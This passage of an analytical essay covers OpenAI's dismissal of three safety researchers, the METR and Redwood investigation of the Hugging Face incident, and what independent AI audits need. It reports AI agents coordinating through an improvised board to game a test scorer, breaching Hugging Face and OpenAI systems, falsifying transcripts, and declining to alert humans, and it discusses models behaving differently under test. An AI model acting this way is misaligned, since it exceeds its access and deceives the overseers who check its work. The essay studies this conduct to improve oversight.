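Wang's case also fits badly with the idea that OpenAI fired the three for talking to an outside group, because she had no known part in METR's investigation. OpenAI most likely dismissed them at the same time because a single internal investigation covered all three, as Free Press Journal's account suggests. The investigators may have found the email while looking for a leak. Wang says the reasons OpenAI gave the three "are simply not adding up", and that people at the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit them.

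### The leak about Astra and the board-level memo

Two further accusations appear nowhere in OpenAI's public statements. The researchers answered them because they had heard that colleagues were repeating them.

One accusation is that the researchers were behind a 1 September article in *The Information*, a technology news site, about OpenAI's ability to monitor Astra. Free Press Journal describes the article's subject as a design that improves the model's performance while making its reasoning steps less visible to people. OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak and began the investigation to find its source.

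The researchers flatly deny this, writing "We were not the source of the leak", and say they do not know who was. They add that they had no reason to leak, because the article undermined their own work on agreements between companies. This is plausible for Balesni in particular. He needed OpenAI's executives to trust him with a delicate negotiation, and he needed other companies to believe that OpenAI would hold back from less readable designs. A story suggesting that OpenAI was already using one would have hurt him with both groups. But someone else with the same worries about monitorability might have thought that publicity was the best way to stop such designs, so the researchers' stated lack of motive is only weak evidence that they were not the source.

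The denial also covers only the article in *The Information*, not the separate suspicion that details of model designs went to Greenblatt, which became public only later. Balesni's statement that he never shared company IP does address that suspicion, at least for himself, and the three jointly wrote that they did not believe they had engaged with outside parties beyond the mandates of their jobs.

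The general worry about Astra was already public by the time of the dismissals. OpenAI had acknowledged the drop in monitorability in its system card two days after the article appeared. If OpenAI still had something to protect, it was the technique, so it might have been very concerned about a leak of the design even while it spoke openly about the safety problem.

The other rumour about the firings concerns what the researchers call "a shared board-level memo". They write that OpenAI never raised it with them, so they had no chance to respond to "what we believe is a mistaken assumption". They don't describe the memo or explain the assumption. A confidential memo to the board would be sensitive information, and Balesni had been dealing with board members, which could explain how the rumour started. There is no public evidence that any of the three shared such a memo improperly.

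### Was this normal at OpenAI?

The researchers' broadest defence is that OpenAI changed the rules on them. "If conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal," they write, nobody at the company can tell what is allowed. Outsiders can partly check whether that conduct had been normal, because OpenAI had fired a safety researcher in similar circumstances before.

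In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, which worked on how people might keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Researchers*, citing *The Information*, reported that OpenAI also fired a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov. After an internal investigation, OpenAI had accused both of leaking information, but it was unclear what information.

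Aschenbrenner disputed the charge and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He shared it about six months before OpenAI fired him, according to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a commentary on his account.

The earlier episode clearly resembles the 2026 firings, and on its face it hurts the researchers' case. OpenAI had shown two years before that it might fire a safety researcher for giving outsiders a document, even one the researcher considered harmless. None of the three worked there at the time, but the episode was well known in their field. Balesni removed sensitive details before he shared anything, which suggests he knew that some sharing was not allowed. So OpenAI had not tolerated all informal sharing before September 2026.

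Aschenbrenner's account, however, would support the researchers' view, if accurate, that OpenAI did not ordinarily dismiss people for such things. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, OpenAI told him that it was firing him, and not just warning him, because of a separate memo about security, which had caused friction over what the company's board should know. Sharing the brainstorming document would then have earned him only a warning by itself. The commentary concludes that if Aschenbrenner was telling the truth, OpenAI had retaliated against a whistleblower, and it reports seeing no denial from the company. But this is one former employee's version of a private conversation.

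OpenAI's dealings with outsiders had also changed a lot by 2026. The Hugging Face investigation required someone at OpenAI to talk to METR and Redwood constantly. What happened to someone who shared a document on his own initiative in 2023 doesn't show what was normal for Korbak in August 2026. The comparison is closer for Balesni, who also chose what to send and judged for himself what was safe to include, although he says his managers knew about the work. It is irrelevant to Wang, whose defence is that she made a mistake and reported it.

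The claim about norms therefore looks reasonable for frequent contact with outside researchers. It is much less convincing for disappearing messages, if the *Journal*'s report is right. Many employees may have used Signal with outsiders, but the researchers' letter does not say so, and showing this would be the most direct way to support their defence.

### Did OpenAI fire them for speaking out?

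In the letter, the researchers avoid saying why they think OpenAI fired them. The News International reported that they said OpenAI fired them for raising concerns about its latest model, but the letter contains no such claim. They were blunter on X, where Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", and Wang wrote that they "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances".

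The researchers have some circumstantial evidence. All three had posted on X in September in favour of slowing frontier AI development or about safety concerns, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny. Korbak had publicly criticised Astra's monitorability. Two of the three had worked on an investigation that embarrassed the company. OpenAI fired the researchers within weeks of all this, without a written explanation.

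But the same timing fits OpenAI's version. The article about Astra appeared on 1 September, the security team reportedly questioned the three later that month, and the dismissals followed, which is about how long one would expect a leak investigation to take. Hundreds of colleagues who shared their view had signed the July letter on pacing, so if OpenAI wanted to punish people for holding it, it is not obvious why it would have picked these three. One answer is that they worked most closely with outsiders, which also made them more likely than most to break a rule about confidential information.

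Both explanations could be true. OpenAI might have found real breaches and then punished them more harshly because the people involved had become a nuisance, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner says happened to him. Testing this would require knowing how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal for work or opened the wrong email, and OpenAI has not published that information. On the public evidence, it seems likely that the company had some genuine concern about how information was being shared, but it is quite unclear whether that concern justified firing any of the three.

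Bot Mutiny wrote on 11 October that it knew of no outside review that had tested either side's account. The *Journal*'s 22 October report added important allegations but did not publish the messages or the findings of OpenAI's investigation.

| Allegation | What the researchers admit | What they dispute | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | He was in close contact with METR as part of his job | That he went outside the mandate of his job | What he sent or said, and which policy it broke |
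| Balesni told outside organisations too much | He shared materials after removing sensitive details | That he shared any company IP | Which materials it objects to, and whether a manager had approved them |
| Wang accessed an executive's email | She opened a sensitive message | That she did so deliberately or hid it | Whether it found that she had opened others |
| Some of the three used disappearing Signal messages with Greenblatt, whom OpenAI suspected of receiving model designs | The letter does not address Signal | That they dealt with outsiders beyond their mandates | Who used the setting, and what evidence it has that designs left the company |
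| The three leaked to *The Information* | Nothing | That they were the source | Whether it believes they were, or has identified anyone else |
| Someone improperly shared a board-level memo | Nothing | The assumption behind the rumour, which they call mistaken | Whether the memo played any part in the dismissals |

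## What did outside investigators find at OpenAI in summer 2026?

The best evidence for the letter's case is the METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The investigators found some things that OpenAI had missed or would not have published, as we would expect if outside scrutiny is as useful as the three researchers believe. But OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, and those terms kept the investigators from examining the company's own mistakes.

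### How the investigation worked

OpenAI (2026) announced the assessment on 29 July, in an update to its first post about the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who joined them on a contract with METR. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits of about two days each between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had originally planned only the first visit.

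OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

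OpenAI gave the investigators the messages and files that agents had posted on their improvised message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for any further data.

The investigators also could not run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them it had cut off its own researchers' access to the model too. The investigators therefore could not rerun a task with one thing changed to see whether the agents would still attack.

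METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators gave OpenAI a private version with more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30, so they paraphrased others. They state at the top of the public version that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

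### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared internal service. An agent posted the first message on the main board late on 8 July. More than 50 agents were using the board within a few hours, and by the end of 13 July agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

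Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title as the report, wrote that the agents took less than four hours to find a general method of producing the right answer to any task without doing the task. They could have submitted those answers and passed. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

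METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents already had the test answers when they attacked, though she reported that media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and that this was the main motive for about 60. Roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The agents broke into another company to make their cheating look honest, which is closer to a plan to deceive whoever marks the test than to the familiar kind of cheating, stealing answers.

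Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% took part in the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of them sent an alert.

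The agents were well organised. One took charge of much of the research into cheating and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might produce information for the rest. Others recruited volunteers, favouring agents with little of their budget left, and sometimes pressed them hard when they hesitated.

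The most important finding for auditors is that agents developed ways to falsify transcripts. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. Many agents had tried to erase something already in their records, but the investigators found none that had succeeded. More skilful falsification would be harder to see, however, and the automated search missed at least one case that the investigators knew about from elsewhere. They expect the true share to be somewhat above 7%.

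Nobody has publicly explained why the attack slowed. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, but don't know what it was. OpenAI does not mention the stoppage in its own report. Activity had already fallen a lot by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, so it is hard to say how much further the attack would have gone.

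### What only the outsiders reported

OpenAI read several drafts of the investigators' report before the two reports came out together, and it acknowledged that their work had informed its analysis. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before its release. Readers therefore can't tell who first found something that both reports describe, so the differences between the reports are more informative.

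| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 1,200 agents on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, about 700 agents in the attack | No totals |
| Falsified records | At least 96 transcripts with false entries | No attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see |
| Leadership | One agent directed much of the cheating research | Describes coordination, but not this agent's role |
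| Sacrifice | Agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group | Not discussed |
| Alerting humans | No agent did, and very few considered it | Not discussed |
| Warnings in May and June | Outside their remit, apart from one event on 26 June | Describes several that staff saw |
| Takeover of OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July | Outside their remit | Described in detail |
| Origins in training | Outside their remit | Cheating and unauthorised communication grew worse during training |

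The table leaves out two of the outside investigators' findings because OpenAI also reported them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary post from the same day, describes the agents' mistaken worry about the scorer and quotes agents that refused to take part.

Wijk and colleagues found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI's own account would have led readers to think the problem was settled, because it said that none of the tampering OpenAI observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI did not count harmless tests as affecting anything. But the investigators guessed that a model checking for cheating would have read the same kind of transcript they did. Whether agents can alter what monitors see matters a lot, because OpenAI's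 plan for preventing another incident relies heavily on automated monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions.

Forlini had noticed that OpenAI's report left out the instructions given to the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly filled this gap with a summary. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach, so vague instructions don't explain what the agents did. The warning also helps explain why the agents expected someone to check.

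Nearly all the revealing facts about OpenAI's conduct come from OpenAI itself. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling that response had not understood what the message board meant, and the agents had a new one the next day.

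Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings, which are arguably the most serious thing anyone learned about OpenAI that summer. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but it did not ask the outside investigators to look into them. The investigation therefore supports only part of the letter's argument. It shows that outsiders with good access can learn a great deal about how models behaved, including some things missing from the company's own account, but not that they would catch a company failing to act on a warning.

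OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim was also outside the investigation's scope, although METR and Redwood were separately testing OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer.

### Three people and 70,000 messages

Three people working for six days have at most 18 person-days. To get through 70,000 messages and files in that time, each person would have to read roughly 3,900 a day, or about one every nine seconds for ten hours. That would leave no time for the transcripts, which came to another 72 per person per day. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and reading one million tokens at an ordinary speed takes about 50 hours.

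The investigators had even less time than this suggests, because they received about 1,000 of the 1,300 transcripts only on the final visit, when they had six person-days left.

The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models. Agents running on Sol searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, sorted messages into categories, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read many messages and some transcript passages themselves, and spot-checked what they could. They acknowledge that they often had to rely on the model's findings without verifying them.

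Some of the mistakes were ordinary. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice these errors, and they believe a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

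Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they could not rule that out and were not confident they would have noticed. Another company's model would have had less obvious reason to side with the agents, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. Running a freely available model on OpenAI's own machines might have avoided both problems. The investigators do not say whether they considered this.

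These weaknesses affect some findings much more than others. The message counts come from fairly simple text searches. To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators had Sol trace 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them. Sol found the exact action for 93 and a likely source for six more. A person can check such matches quickly. The breakdown of motives is less certain because the investigators did not have time to inspect the classifications closely.

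The investigators' conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive humans warrants the most caution, because it depends on Sol recognising deception, and Sol had been too lenient in judging it. OpenAI reported much the same conclusion, but its review also relied on automated monitoring, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

A larger team would have helped only up to a point. Even with ten times as many person-days, each person would have faced about 390 messages a day, plus seven very long transcripts. The investigators wrote that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI assistance. Any auditor of an incident this size will probably have to rely on AI models too, and will need some reason to trust them.

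### Who set the terms

Critics objected that the team was too small and its scope too narrow, and that OpenAI should not get credit for an independent investigation when it could edit the result. The investigators themselves disclosed most of the facts behind these objections.

OpenAI said it ended the period covered on 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts support this, and the date makes sense for a study of that attack. But over the next six days, agents gained full administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. Anyone who wanted to know how close the company had come to losing control of its models would have wanted those days included.

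The power to redact is more troubling in principle, though there is little sign that OpenAI used it to hide the main findings. The published report still describes falsified records and hundreds of agents joining an attack that many recognised as outside their task, without any of them telling a human. The investigators could also use the statement at the top to signal that OpenAI had removed something important. Most of the redactions they describe protect intellectual property, such as details of how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. Leaving out those details makes it harder to work out where the behaviour came from.

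OpenAI also gave feedback beyond its redactions, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Readers can't compare the drafts, so they can't tell whether the final version is milder, or by how much.

METR needs AI companies to keep letting it in, and a company that dislikes one report can decline to invite it back. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

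That candid admission suggests reading some parts of the report more cautiously than others. The numbers and the descriptions of what agents did are specific, and OpenAI has the same records and could have challenged them. A wish to stay on good terms would be most likely to show in the warmer passages, including the praise for OpenAI's openness and for the "excellent precedent" it had set. The praise may still be deserved, since few companies have let outsiders read the raw reasoning of their unreleased models after an embarrassing failure.

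The investigators can best answer the complaint about access by pointing out that OpenAI kept giving them more. After the first visit, they asked for a much broader set of transcripts. OpenAI said that would take substantial extra time, and the investigators agreed to go ahead without it as long as they could describe the gap. In their next draft, on 7 August, they warned that the roughly 285 transcripts they had seen appeared to contain only a minority of the relevant activity, so they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated their check on a larger sample, estimated the share at about 30%, and on 12 August invited them back to see a fuller set.

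The third visit changed the report a great deal. The investigators learned only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying transcripts, which is the finding that matters most to future auditors. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent, usually the one directing much of the work. Until then, they had misunderstood how the agents had organised themselves.

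The investigators had no power to demand the extra records, and the terms they published did not oblige OpenAI to invite them back. But OpenAI had agreed that they could describe the limits of what they had seen, and the prospect of a public report based on less than a third of the evidence probably helped to change the company's mind.

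## What would make an outside audit independent and informative?

The people who investigated OpenAI in the summer of 2026 were skilled and candid, but the terms of their visit determined much of what they could find out. Any later audit will face the same problem. It may lack independence because the company can shape the result, or be uninformative because a careless company would pass as easily as a careful one. An academic who tests ChatGPT from home is independent but sees very little, while OpenAI's safety staff see a great deal but can publish only what OpenAI allows.

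OpenAI accepts the general case for outside assessment, writing in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it helps to validate safety claims and protects against blind spots. The disagreement is about the terms of that assessment. Within a week of Sam Altman's pledge, a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, set conditions for embedding evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

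*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what good terms would look like. Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. He told Fortune (2026) that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" on working with outside experts. The paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would do some of the auditing, so they have a stake in the conclusion that the industry needs more auditing. But they are frank about how badly audits have failed elsewhere.

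### Scope

A company that sets the scope of its own audit can steer auditors towards whatever it does best. Brundage and colleagues describe one version of this, "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the well-guarded public product and never see a riskier model that the company uses internally. Their report will then mislead readers about the company, even if everything in it is true. An unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so an audit of ChatGPT would have missed it.

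The company can also narrow the question an auditor is asked to answer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by leading AI developers, distinguishes between checking how a developer did its own assessments and applying independent methods. Checking the developer's work is cheaper and will catch sloppiness, but it leaves the developer's choice of tests largely unquestioned.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that auditors try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims, which gives them a definite question to answer. For instance, an auditor could test OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm before the Hugging Face breach. But the developer writes the claims, and vague ones are easy to defend. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before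 deployment. They want auditors to also measure companies against the law and industry best practice, and to be able to widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected.

No company will agree to an unlimited inquiry. As a workable compromise, the company and the auditors could agree on a starting scope, and the auditors could ask to extend it and publish any refusal.

### Access

METR published its own statement of what investigators need on 28 July 2026, the day before its staff first went to OpenAI's offices. It concerns root-cause investigations, which try to establish why an AI system misbehaved as well as what it did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list:

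| Access METR wants | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Whether the model would do it again, or do something worse, in slightly different circumstances |
| Read complete transcripts, or use the original environments | What the agents did, in what order, and whether they colluded or deceived anyone |
| Interview staff | Which safeguards were active and how people responded |
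| Use an AI model to search the training data | How often similar incidents occurred during training |
| Remove parts of the training data and train again (an "ablation") | Whether those parts contributed to the behaviour |

Ablations are likely to be the most expensive item, and METR treats them as an extra for especially thorough investigations. The only items on the list that OpenAI provided in the summer were transcripts and interviews.

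A routine audit also needs access to code and settings. The same model can become more dangerous when a company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter, so auditors must check that the version they tested is the one in use. Records of computing use also help auditors find training runs that nobody told them about, because those runs would have used a lot of computing power.

Outsiders have mostly had to make do with black-box testing, in which they send a model questions or tasks and see only what comes back. This can prove that a model is capable of something dangerous, since one working cyberattack is enough. It is much worse at proving the opposite. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no misbehaviour. The true rate could still be about 0.3%, because at that rate 1,000 clean tests in a row would happen about one time in 20:

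(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

A company that then launched 30,000 agents might see about 90 of them misbehave. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, and it doesn't account for how agents behave in groups. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident reached milestones together that none could have reached alone.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They also made the cost estimates, which they stress are very uncertain.

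| Level | Typical length | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its chain of thought, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some access to model internals, samples of training logs and data, incident records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
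| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and internal communications about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

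They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

Altman's "employee level" doesn't correspond to any of these, so people can easily dispute whether OpenAI has kept the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the November programme falls short of it.

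More access doesn't help much if the company picks what the auditors see. As the title of a 2026 Brookings publication puts it, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw random samples of records themselves and count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

### Payment

An auditor has a reason to be lenient when the company it audits chooses and pays it. A fee that doesn't depend on the result does not remove that reason, because the auditor will still want the next contract. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often consider an audit firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. There are so few frontier AI developers that an auditor specializing in them could hardly stay below that share.

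METR avoids the problem by refusing fees. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. But in the summer it accepted free use of models from OpenAI that was worth as much as an entire level 1 audit might cost, and it still needs companies to invite it back.

Audits could be funded by insurers, a regulator-run fund, or an industry-wide levy instead of by the company being audited. Insurers look attractive because they would lose money if an auditor were too lenient. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these options yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. None of them would give an auditor access without the company's consent or a legal right to it.

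Owning shares is another source of bias. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. This rule is hard to follow because many of the best-qualified people used to work at AI companies and own shares they can't easily sell. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They also want a strict separation between auditing and consulting, which would matter for Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has taken on as an evaluator.

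### Editing and publication

Companies have good reasons to keep some findings private. A detailed account of a break-in could help the next attacker, and a description of a new training method could help a rival. Withholding them becomes a problem when the company can also change the audit's conclusions, or when it alone decides whether the missing material mattered.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and the relevant executives. The public would get a shorter version, with the auditor's statement that it is a fair summary, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. The company could correct factual errors at fixed points, and its objections would be recorded. The summer report came with no record of company objections.

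In early 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta let METR test their internal models for a joint study of the risk from agents inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the process as giving METR "more editorial independence" than earlier outside evaluations had allowed. The companies still had a say over which non-public evidence METR could disclose, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

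Withholding a whole report is worse than trimming it. If a company commissions five audits and publishes only the three that went well, the public sees a perfect record. A company could prevent this by announcing each audit, with its scope and publication date, before anyone knows the result. Anthropic has partly done this by stating in advance that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

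### Time

The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That aim is sensible, but the developer also has its launch schedule to consider when it chooses the dates. If the auditors arrive a week before a launch, any problem they find means a delay, and nearly everyone at the company will want them to finish quickly.

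According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full root-cause investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Routine findings go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, repeating the review after a major training run, release or incident, and using automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. An auditor's approval would lapse when the facts behind it changed.

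Auditors who work beside a company's staff for years tend to adopt the staff's views. Rotating the individual auditors would help, as would a waiting period before an auditor can take a job at the company.

### After a bad finding

Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. Outsiders have trouble checking whether they do, because companies make many of the relevant decisions in private. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines how companies have responded to evaluations, but it has to rely on public evidence.

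A company can ignore an audit's findings unless something obliges it to respond. At OpenAI, the auditors would need to give their full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and the company would need to respond in writing by a set date. The auditors should then test the fix. A developer can train a model to pass a test without changing the tendency the test is meant to detect, so Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to train on auditors' test material.

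Auditors may also need protection. Brundage and colleagues worry that a small auditing organisation could be sued after a critical report hurts a company's share price, and might therefore decline to audit the riskiest systems. Companies could promise in the contract not to retaliate.

### Two models from other industries

Supporters of AI audits often compare them to financial audits. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that outside verification could become a trusted signal, as financial audits have. The comparison works well for routine audits. Accountants regularly read a company's most sensitive records without giving them to competitors, and they examine the procedures that produce the figures as well as the figures. An AI auditor could likewise review a developer's test results in confidence and examine how they were produced.

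An accountant can check a company's books against agreed standards and bank statements, but an AI auditor has no agreed standard for how monitorable a model must be and no equivalent outside record to consult. Financial auditors also miss problems. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, companies that collapsed after large frauds, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few big clients. After Enron, the United States set up a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, and the paper recommends an equivalent for AI.

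Air-accident investigation is a better guide for responding to an incident like the Hugging Face attack. Congress separated the US crash investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's regulators. The board can subpoena records, and it takes no fee from the airline or manufacturer. Manufacturers, who know the aircraft best, lend it engineers, but the board writes and publishes the conclusions. It can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, although the department must reply formally to those it receives. In an AI investigation on these lines, the company would help but wouldn't control the scope or the report.

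The accident-investigation model fits AI less well in other ways. A plane crash is hard to hide, whereas an AI company may be the only one that knows its agents misbehaved. Flight recorders are built to survive a crash, but some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified entries in their own transcripts. AI investigators do have the advantage of being able to run the AI again, if the company lets them. The biggest limitation is that accident investigators usually start work after the damage is done. If people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, there might be no chance to apply what investigators learned.

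Regulators also check aircraft before they fly, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can fail when a regulator leaves too much to the manufacturer. Two crashes killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing had certified 96% of the parts itself. Some of its employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Embedded assessors would also work inside the company, but a different organisation would employ them, which protects them only if the company can't easily get rid of that organisation.

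### Objections

*Auditors may leak secrets.* An organisation that holds confidential material from several rival AI companies is an obvious target. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents that it called near-misses. In March, attackers got into a researcher's badly protected app, stole a key to publicly available models, and used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. In May, while other attackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally exposed a database that contained some sensitive model output. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case.

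METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public services onto separate infrastructure. Auditors can reduce the danger further by working at the company's offices on its devices, so that the most valuable secrets never leave. But the company could then watch how they test its models. Brundage and colleagues favour secure computing environments that protect each side from the other, but at the time of their paper Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried one such system only on small models that were not in commercial use. AVERI has since run a pilot of secure access for auditors, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The risk of leaks justifies strict limits on what auditors may copy or take away, but it is a weaker reason to limit what they may look at.

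The science of testing AI models for safety is immature. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that there were many questions about the state of the field. Brundage and colleagues concede that there are no generally accepted criteria for a frontier AI audit and that common tests vary in quality. They estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on such evaluations. Two competent auditors could disagree about how dangerous the same model is.

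This is a good reason to distrust any auditor who declares a model safe, but not a reason to trust the company's own evaluators more, since they rely on the same science. Much useful auditing needs no advanced science. An auditor can check whether staff followed up an alert, whether monitoring covered every agent, or whether the company ran the tests it said it had run. OpenAI's worst mistakes before the Hugging Face attack were of this ordinary kind.

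*Models may behave differently when tested.* This problem already made Astra's results hard to interpret. At worst, auditors could run thousands of tests and learn only how a model behaves when it is being tested. More realistic tests would help for a while, but more capable models would probably get better at recognizing them as tests.

Apollo Research treats this as a reason for deeper access. Auditors inside a company can examine records of the model's everyday work, where it has less reason to suspect a test, and look for earlier signs of the behaviour in training. They can also assess the safeguards meant to contain a model that misbehaves, which matter whether or not its good behaviour is genuine. These checks still could not rule out that the model behaves well because it thinks someone might be watching.

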